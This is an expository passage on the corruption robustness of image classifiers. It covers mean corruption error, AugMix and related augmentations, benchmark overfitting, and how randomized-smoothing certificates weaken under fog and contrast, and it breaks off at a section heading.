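Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal level. Fog, for instance, tends to hide objects more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed baseline. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Its *corruption error* for c is

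CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100.

Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 65% at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 55%, 65%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The classifier's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the two sums, 225/375, or 60%. If its corruption errors were 50% for brightness and 70% for contrast, its mean corruption error over the three corruptions would be 60%.

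ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 25 million parameters, has an mCE of 76.7. This means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. Its corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured a plain average error of 58.1% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. On clean images the network is wrong about 24% of the time.

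Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes an improvement count more on corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer errors. If AlexNet is wrong on 50% of brightened images and 75% of foggy ones, lowering a classifier's error by 10 points reduces its corruption error by 20 points for brightness and about 13 for fog.

A classifier can also have a low mCE just because it is accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which counts only the increase in error over clean images, for both the classifier and AlexNet. By this measure, they found no real progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

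Scores from different papers are hard to compare. ResNet-50 has the same clean error in two papers, but an mCE of 76.7 in one and 80.6 in the other. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups prepare the images in slightly different ways. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) use 19 corruptions and replace AlexNet with a hypothetical baseline that is always wrong, so their mCE is a plain average error.

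### An average over random changes

A certificate covers the worst change in a set, whereas the mCE averages over random changes. Suppose a classifier fails on one in five fog patterns for every photograph. Its accuracy is 80% in random fog but zero if an attacker chooses the fog. A good mCE therefore does not guarantee anything about a particular image, though an average is easy to estimate by sampling and can come with a statistical guarantee.

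The average also depends on how much weight each corruption gets. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in the real world. ImageNet-C, however, has as many images with heavy frost as with slight pixelation. Cameras in a desert or a harbour would need different weights.

A single average can also hide differences between classifiers. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers at seven levels of contrast and found that their ranking changed with the level. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 types of corruption to models that answer questions about images. It ranks the models by the mCE but judges the risk of deploying them by their largest drop in accuracy and their rate of severe failures.

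### AugMix

Networks trained on corrupted images tend to memorise the particular corruptions they see. Earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur does not protect against other kinds. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) instead trained networks on random mixtures of simple edits, such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels). It left out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast or brightness.

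For each training image x, AugMix works as follows:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, each with a random strength, and apply them to x one after another. Do this three times to get three altered images, c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x).
2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that sum to one, and average the three images pixel by pixel with these weights.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the result with the original.

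The final image is

m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)).

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and m from a Beta distribution. With the default settings, all combinations of weights are equally likely, and so are all values of m. Mixing is meant to add variety while keeping the image recognisable. A long chain of edits can make an image unrecognisable, but averaging the images produced by several short chains and blending the result with the original usually gives an image close to the original.

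AugMix also changes what the network learns from these images. It makes two mixed versions of x and compares the network's predicted class probabilities for the original, p, with those for the two versions, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

L(p, y) + λ·JS(p; p₁; p₂),

where L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. With M as their average,

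JS(p; p₁; p₂) = ⅓(KL[p‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]),

where KL[p‖M] is the sum over all classes of p·log(p/M). Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first one a probability of 90% on the original, 90% on one mixed version and 30% on the other. The average is 70%, and the divergence is about 0.19. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The label enters only through the prediction for the original, so the mixed versions teach the network to be consistent and nothing else.

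Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C. A network with standard training had an average error of 26.9%. Random chains of edits without mixing reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term reduced it further to 14.7%. Mixing without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4, the best result at the time. Clean error also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

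Adversarial training helped much less against corruptions. Averaged over four networks, it reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2% and more than tripled the error on clean images. With AugMix, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 12.5%. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) also reports a much larger gain against attacks than against corruptions. Its network, modelled on human eye movements, improved on its baseline by 27% under attack but by only 3% under natural corruptions.

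### Whether one method helps with every shift

Simulated corruptions are only one way in which new images can differ from training images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected four test sets of real images to cover others:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops, with separate test sets for a different country, year or camera.
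- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item is hidden.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes training images through a network that compresses or sharpens images, while randomly altering its internal computations. The images come out distorted but recognisable. The table shows a ResNet-50's scores on three of the test sets after different kinds of training. On the clothing test set, the score is mean average precision, where higher is better.

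| Training | ImageNet-R, error | Shops in France, error | Clothing, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 56.7% | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 57.4% | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5% | 59.3% | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 55.4% | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 59.1% | 56.3 |

On ImageNet-R, several methods helped, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error further, to 53.2%. No method helped much on images of French shops. The networks were trained on shops in North America, where the standard network's error was 27.2%, and error roughly doubled in France regardless of the training method. On clothing, the small gains mostly matched gains on ordinary test images, so they reflect better general accuracy rather than better robustness. Pretraining on ten times as much labelled data helped on ImageNet-C but barely on ImageNet-R, where the error was 62.8%.

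Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested consistently improves robustness. Distorting training images seems to help when the test images differ in texture and fine detail, as blurred photos and paintings do, but it does little when the objects themselves look different, as French shopfronts do. So robustness to corruptions is a poor predictor of how well a classifier will work in a new country.

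### Training with a learned model of snow or rain

AugMix does not try to make its images look like weather. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed to learn what a corruption looks like from examples. A generator network G takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns the same scene in, say, snow. The numbers control how the snow looks. A classifier f then trains on the problem

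minimise over f the average over (x, y) of [max over z of L(f(G(x, z)), y)].

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that it searches over kinds of snow instead of pixel changes. Here too the maximum can only be approximated, either by taking a single random z, by drawing several and keeping the one with the highest loss, or by improving z step by step using the gradient of the loss. Each step of the search adds computation to training.

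Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared these options on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images in 14 classes. In the heaviest snow, all three gave about 76% accuracy, while networks trained without a generator stayed below 70%. The results for the heaviest rain were less even:

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Clear images only | 57.9% |
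| Adversarial training on pixels | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Generator at severity 5, one random z | 59.2% |
| Generator at severity 5, worst of ten | 59.5% |
| Generator at severity 5, gradient search | 62.8% |
| Generator at severity 2, one random z | 66.1% |
| Generator at severity 2, gradient search | 70.2% |

With heavy simulated rain in training, the two options that need less computation beat a network trained without rain by less than two points. Surprisingly, lighter rain in training worked much better, though the same was not true of snow. Anyone using this method would therefore have to tune the severity on examples of the weather in question. The generator also made the networks less overconfident. In the heaviest rain, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 20 to 22 percentage points, compared with more than 30 for the networks trained without the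 generator.

The comparison puts AugMix at a disadvantage because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained it without its consistency term. That term added only about two points on CIFAR-10-C, though, so its absence probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. The generator-trained networks also had the advantage of being trained on the corruption used in the test. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier has only four layers, and the makers of CURE-TSR added the snow and rain artificially. AugMix had matched or exceeded the accuracy of the generator methods in earlier work on brightness and contrast, which are easy to imitate with a formula.

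### Overfitting to the benchmark

AugMix excludes ImageNet-C's corruptions from training, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this does not make the test independent of the training. For example, AugMix can overlay several shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like motion blur. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of simple operations and measured how closely each combination could imitate each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, closer imitation was clearly associated with lower error.

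They then built a second test set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), from ten corruptions that look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 does about equally well on both sets.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
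| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on unfamiliar corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. The unfamiliar corruptions are not simply harder, because networks made robust by methods other than data augmentation showed no consistent drop on them. Part of AugMix's benefit is therefore general, and the rest comes from the similarity between its augmentations and the ImageNet-C corruptions.

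Siedel and colleagues found the same limit for noise. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, and added random noise with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.5. Average error over all corruptions fell from 51.3% to 46.3%, but error on the non-noise corruptions stayed at about 46%, and error on clean images rose from 23.2% to 29.0%. Mixing several kinds of noise reduced error on the non-noise corruptions to 41.8%. This matters for randomized smoothing because its base classifiers usually learn from Gaussian noise alone.

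### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested many networks under the same conditions, which makes its scores easier to compare than figures from separate papers. Early in training, the paper's own method keeps the filters near the input whose output changes least under corruption and replaces the rest with flipped or shuffled copies of those it kept. The table gives the mCE on three test sets. One of them, ImageNet-3DCC, builds on *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022), which made simulated corruptions more realistic by accounting for the scene's geometry. In real fog, for example, distant objects fade more than near ones.

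| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| The same with Yang and colleagues' method | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
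| The same with Yang and colleagues' method | 82.9% | 50.7 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

These six networks rank in the same order on all three test sets, which is good evidence that ImageNet-C measures something more general than robustness to its own 15 corruptions. Individual gains transfer less reliably. Yang and colleagues' method improves the modern ResNet-50 by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 and 1.4 on the other two sets. The largest improvements in the table come from general improvements in training and from a newer, larger network. AugMix gains only 3.9 points here, compared with 12.2 in the original paper, perhaps because the training differed.

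Networks trained on huge collections of web images may already have seen the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that these networks' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off near the top, but it is unclear whether they can handle new corruptions or only those they saw in training. The paper therefore introduces six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

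The new distortions separate the networks much better. In a task with 16 classes, one large network was 99.8% accurate on clean images, but only 45.2% accurate on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers. Training on these distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. Even so, the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress with unexpected images, although the networks and the volunteers tended to make different mistakes.

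In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes altered these numbers enough to reduce the accuracy of classifiers that relied on them.

### Synthetic and real corruptions

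All these test sets use simulated corruptions, and performance in simulated fog may not predict performance in real fog. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues compared many networks on simulated and natural changes and concluded that methods such as data augmentation do little for robustness to natural ones.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes this. Every kind of method that helped on ImageNet-C (larger networks, self-attention, more varied training images and pretraining) also helped on Real Blurry Images. But this test covers only blur, which is probably among the easiest corruptions to simulate. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both groups could be right, because gains carry over only to real images that look like the simulated ones, and the two groups used different images.

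More recent evidence comes from ACDC, a set of street scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel with a category such as road, car or person. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between networks' average performance under simulated corruptions and their performance on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same result and concludes that researchers do not need to collect photographs of real bad weather.

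The correlation shows that networks which do well in simulated weather tend to do well in real weather, but this may be only because some networks are better at everything. It does not show that a method which improves a given network in simulation will also improve it outdoors. Yang and colleagues tested their method in both settings, scoring it by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With the network Mask2Former, the score rose from 40.8% to 47.1% on artificially corrupted street scenes but fell from 47.1% to 46.9% on ACDC. With another network, GCNet, it rose by 3.5 points in simulation and 3.8 on ACDC. Simulated corruptions are a reasonable way to choose between existing networks, but a new training method still needs to be tested in real weather.

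## How classifiers with ℓ2 certificates fare on corrupted images

Since a large certified radius requires high accuracy under Gaussian noise, classifiers with ℓ2 certificates might gain some robustness to the other 14 corruptions in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Experiments published between 2019 and 2023 found clear gains on pixelation, JPEG compression and other kinds of noise. Smoothed classifiers and networks trained on noise did worse than ordinary networks on fog and low contrast.

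### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images have the same cause. Take a classifier with a flat decision boundary that mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, where μ is below one half. The closest image that it mislabels lies at ℓ2 distance

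d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same formula as the certified radius, because −Φ⁻¹(μ) equals Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), and 1 − μ is the share of noisy copies with the right label. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, while a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54. A classifier that mislabels only 1% of the noisy copies therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

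Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction, though individual images can deviate a lot. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at 0.024.

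A related result holds for every classifier. If it mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which sets a minimum on how much a region of given probability grows when its boundary moves outwards by a given distance. The result concerns distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image. At σ = 0.6, errors can be more than 5.0 away from a typical noisy copy only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵.

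For Gaussian noise, accuracy on randomly changed images is closely linked to the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested whether this link extends to other corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, they compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and two trained on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to a maximum σ. The overall average excludes Gaussian noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
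|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |

Classifiers trained on noise or adversarial examples do better on average than ordinary ones, but much worse on fog and contrast. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, the ordinary network was right on 86% of images, the adversarially trained one on 55%, and the one trained on mild noise on 19%. On ImageNet, training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

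Even the gain on noise can be fragile. The ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the same noisy images saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

None of these networks was a smoothed classifier, but most of the base classifiers used in smoothing are trained with the same kind of noise, so they could be expected to share the weakness.

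### Certified radii around corrupted images

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tests classifiers on corrupted images by certifying a ball around each one. Such a certificate guarantees that small further changes to a foggy picture won't change the classifier's answer, but not that the foggy and clear pictures get the same answer.

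They measured the average certified radius, which falls when a classifier makes more mistakes or its correct answers become less secure. They grouped the 15 corruptions by spatial frequency, which describes how quickly a change varies across the picture. It is high for noise, which differs from one pixel to the next, and low for haze, which varies slowly. The table shows results on CIFAR-10-C at σ = 0.25, averaged over severities, for plain training on noise and for two improved methods.

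| Images | Noise training | With consistency training | With FourierMix and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| High frequency (noise, pixelation, JPEG) | 0.435 | 0.520 | 0.521 |
| Middle (blurs, elastic stretching) | 0.353 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| Low frequency (brightness, snow, frost, fog, contrast) | 0.301 | 0.346 | 0.384 |
| Brightness alone | 0.439 | 0.485 | 0.517 |
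| Fog alone | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.275 |
| Contrast alone | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.220 |

With plain noise training, the average certified radius fell by 6% on high-frequency corruptions and by 35% on low-frequency ones. Fog reduced it by 59% and contrast by 70%. SmoothAdv and MACER, two training methods designed to enlarge certified radii, gave larger radii on clean images but showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, the average radius over all corruptions was 57% smaller than on clean images.

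Sun and colleagues tested whether the trend was specific to CIFAR-10-C by adding a single wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to each test image, at every frequency in turn. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies under all three training methods, and was much higher for high frequencies. They concluded that certified classifiers were not ready for real-world use.

### Why pixel noise does little against fog

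Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies. Relative to the image, the noise is therefore strongest at high frequencies. Sun and colleagues argue that training on such noise biases a network towards handling high-frequency changes.

Smoothing noise helps with some corruptions but not others, even when they change the image by the same ℓ2 distance. Suppose a poor sensor has already added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 image, and the smoothed classifier adds its own with σ = 0.25. The variances add, so the base classifier sees noise with standard deviation √(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.27, only slightly more than in training. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 also changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 5.54, but entirely in one direction. The smoothing noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in any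 one direction, so the brightened image is 22 standard deviations from the original. The noise is too small to mask that change, so the base classifier has to handle it without help from smoothing.

Training on noise does not prepare a classifier for a shift in the overall brightness or colour of an image, because the random changes to individual pixels almost cancel out. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.25 typically moves the average value of a colour channel by only two of the 255 brightness levels.

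The same limit applies to purification, in which a generative model cleans an image before classification. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it in small steps with a denoising model, and average the classifier's outputs over several runs. They interpret the result as a form of randomized smoothing. They add noise because it can screen out an attacker's change, which they assume to be small, but thick fog changes an image by a large amount.

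Frequency is only part of the explanation. Brightness is a low-frequency corruption, but it reduced the average radius by just 5%. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group would have an average radius of 0.393, larger than the middle group's. A network can evidently learn from ordinary training images to tolerate brightness changes, so fog and contrast must be harder for some reason besides their frequency.

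That difficulty probably comes from faint detail. Halving an image's contrast and then adding noise at σ = 0.25 gives the same picture, apart from scale, as adding noise at σ = 0.5 to the original. Smoothing a low-contrast image is therefore as hard as smoothing the original with stronger noise. Fog washes out detail in a similar way. A base classifier that has learned to treat faint variation as noise may also ignore a faint object, which would explain why the noise-trained networks of Ford and colleagues failed on low-contrast images even without added noise at test time.

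This also means that some loss of certified radius is unavoidable. In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, plain noise training gave an average radius of 0.424 on clean CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25 and 0.525 at σ = 0.5. A classifier at σ = 0.25 that perfectly undid the halving of contrast would get the same votes as the σ = 0.5 classifier, but all its distances would be half as long. Its average radius would be about 0.26, 38% below the 0.424 at full contrast.

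Sun and colleagues blame the certified methods rather than the images, because networks trained for corruption robustness without certificates keep high accuracy on the same low-frequency corruptions. But they are comparing the accuracy of networks that add no noise with the certified radius of classifiers that do. High accuracy shows that the objects are still recognisable, but it doesn't show that a large certified radius around the images is possible.

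### Training on more frequencies

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix, which alters training images at all frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). FourierMix works as follows:

1. Multiply the amplitude of every wave by a random factor, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest setting, and shift its phase by a small random amount.
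2. Turn the waves back into an image and blend it with a copy of the original that has undergone a random geometric change.
3. Make three such images and mix them with each other and the original, as in AugMix.

Because the factors are multiplicative, every frequency changes in proportion to its strength in the image. The training also rewards consistent predictions both across noisy copies of the same image and across its altered versions.

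FourierMix with a consistency term raised the average certified radius over all corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.460. Most of the gain came from consistency. The consistency training that Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020 reached 0.439 without FourierMix, while FourierMix without a consistency term reached only 0.388. FourierMix did help where noise training is weak, but even with the full method the radius in fog was only about half of that on clean images. Its advantage over consistency training was very small on ImageNet-C (0.399 against 0.395) and slightly larger on the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄ (0.413 against 0.395).

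Sun and colleagues also built CIFAR-10-F, a collection of 192 test sets that concentrate noise at different frequencies. Classifiers trained with AugMix did relatively well at low frequencies, while those trained on noise did so at high ones. FourierMix did well across the range and beat AugMix by 11.8% on average when both used the two-level consistency training. CIFAR-10-F may favour FourierMix because both alter images through their frequencies, although their formulas differ.

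### Confidence-aware training

Jeong and colleagues obtained better results on corrupted images using Gaussian noise as the only corruption in training. Their method makes four noisy copies of each training image and treats the share that the network labels correctly as the network's confidence in that image. If confidence is low, the network learns only from the easiest copies, because forcing it to fit copies that are too noisy to recognize can reduce accuracy on other images. If confidence is high, the method also searches near the copies for the most damaging noise and trains on it.

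The table compares this method's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with that of plain noise training, again at σ = 0.25. Accuracy means certified accuracy at radius zero, so abstentions count as errors.

| Images | Radius, noise training | Radius, confidence-aware | Accuracy, noise training | Accuracy, confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.424 | 0.562 | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| All corruptions | 0.343 | 0.475 | 64.4% | 70.1% |
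| Gaussian noise | 0.412 | 0.544 | 70.8% | 76.8% |
| Fog | 0.197 | 0.293 | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| Contrast | 0.146 | 0.228 | 39.4% | 37.8% |

Accuracy rose by almost six points on average, which is substantial for a method that uses no information about blur or snow. It did not improve on fog or contrast. The certified radii grew on those two corruptions, but they also grew on clean images. Corruptions reduced the average radius by 19% with noise training and by 15% with confidence-aware training, so most of the improvement reflects larger radii on clean and corrupted images alike. Accuracy for each corruption was measured on 100 images at each of five severities, so differences of one or two points are unreliable.

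MNIST-C is a set of handwritten digits with 15 corruptions, such as rotation, spatter and fog. Of the seven methods compared, confidence-aware training had the largest average certified radius, 0.693, but the lowest accuracy on MNIST-C, 85.7%. Plain noise training had a radius of 0.629 and an accuracy of 87.0%. On brightened digits, accuracy was 91.6% with noise training and 64.5% with confidence-aware training. On foggy digits, it was 54.7% and 35.8%, respectively.

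### Combining a smoothed classifier with an ordinary one

The most favourable figures come from the method that Jeong and Shin published in 2023, which runs several smoothed classifiers in turn. They reported *empirical accuracy*, which counts the smoothed classifier's answer or, if it abstains, the ordinary classifier's prediction on the unaltered input. Despite the similar name, this is not accuracy under attack, and the fallback answers have no certificate.

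Abstaining more often can raise this measure of empirical accuracy. A smoothed classifier that always abstained would have exactly the empirical accuracy of the ordinary classifier. Jeong and Shin varied the share of votes a class needs before the smoothed classifier answers. Raising it from 50% to 95% increased empirical accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 84.8% to 97.8%, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 37.2% to 16.7%.

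They also tried an ensemble that uses both classifiers on every image. It treats the smoothed classifier's vote shares as a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each class is, and updates it with the ordinary network's scores. It ranks each class by the sum of the logarithms of its vote share and its score, with slightly less weight on the votes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 in the last two columns.

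| Images | Ordinary classifier | Diffusion smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Two noise levels | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 88.8% | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 83.7% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Frosted glass | 85.7% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| JPEG compression | 88.5% | 85.8% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Fog | 97.0% | 78.9% | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Contrast | 97.5% | 75.7% | 81.2% | 97.4% |
| All corruptions | 93.4% | 84.9% | 89.1% | 95.0% |

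The ensemble raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 88.8% to 95.0%, according to the paper's summary (its tables give the starting point as 89.1%). The ordinary classifier scored 93.4%, which was already close to the best published result at the time. The ensemble made about a quarter fewer errors than the ordinary classifier, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Nearly all of that gain comes from noise, frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression. On fog and contrast, the smoothed classifier is far worse than the ordinary one. The ensemble does well on these two corruptions because the ordinary network's scores outweigh the votes. Jeong and Shin give no certificate for the ensemble. The smoothed classifier's certificate does not apply to it, because a small adversarial change can alter the ordinary network's scores.

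### Why the reported figures differ so much

The studies largely agree on the facts, although an average of 95% on CIFAR-10-C seems hard to square with the warning that certified classifiers are unfit for real-world use. When Jeong and colleagues repeated plain noise training, they got average radii of 0.197 in fog and 0.146 under low contrast, close to the 0.187 and 0.137 of Sun and colleagues. The studies differ mainly in the base classifier they use and in what they count as a correct answer.

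The 2021 study trained its CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, whereas Jeong and Shin started from CLIP, a large model OpenAI trained on image and text pairs from the web. With plain noise training at σ = 0.25 and no denoiser, their CLIP-based classifier reached 88.3% empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 88.8% for diffusion denoising at the same σ. The denoiser therefore contributed little on corrupted images at this noise level, and pretraining probably contributed much more.

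The fallback's effect is easiest to separate from the stronger model's on clean images. With plain noise training at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius zero was 76.6% in the 2022 experiments and 87.0% with CLIP. Counting the ordinary classifier's answers after abstentions raised the CLIP figure to 92.7%, so roughly ten points of the difference came from the stronger model and six from the fallback. The 2023 paper does not report certified accuracy or certified radii on CIFAR-10-C, so it does not show whether better base classifiers also reduce the loss of certified radius in fog.

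## Certificates for image transformations that have a formula

Pixel noise would have to be strong enough to hide the picture to certify an ordinary brightness change. However, the smoothing proof also works when a classifier randomises something other than pixels. A single number describes a uniform brightness change, so the classifier can randomise that number and take a vote over copies of the image at different brightness levels. The proof then gives a range of brightness shifts that cannot change the classifier's prediction.

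*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) and *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for *semantic transformations*, which have only a few parameters and keep the meaning of the image. A rotation, for example, has one parameter, the angle. A certificate for rotation covers a range of angles, however large the resulting pixel changes are.

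### Brightness

Suppose a smoothed classifier adds the same random shift ε to every pixel in each copy of an image, drawing a new ε for each copy from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If someone has already brightened the image by b, the total shift is b + ε. The base classifier therefore receives images from the same family, with shifts centred at b instead of 0.

These are two bell curves of equal width whose centres are a distance |b| apart, exactly as in the proof for pixel noise. If the winning class has a share p of the votes on the original image, the answer cannot change as long as

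|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the certified brightness shift is 0.3 × 2.326, or about 0.70 of the full scale from black to white, which is 178 of the 255 brightness levels. Pixel noise with the same σ and p also gives a radius of 0.70, but that radius bounds the ℓ2 norm of the change across all pixels. On an ImageNet input, a uniform brightness shift with that norm is less than half a level.

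The guarantee is much narrower, however, and covers only uniformly brighter or darker versions of the picture. The base classifier's task is also easier, because a network can recognise a darkened image much more easily than a very noisy one. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 70.0% of test images against every brightness shift of up to 40% of the scale. The smoothed classifier was 72.2% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network.

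The formula holds only if pixel values can go below 0 or above 1, which an ordinary image file does not allow. Brightening a pixel of value 0.8 by 0.4 should give 1.2, but the file clips it to 1.0. Darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8, so clipped shifts do not combine by addition, as the proof requires. Li and colleagues certify unclipped changes only. A shift of 0.70 would clip most pixels in most photographs, so a certificate of that size mostly covers images with pixel values outside the allowed range.

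### Transformations that compose

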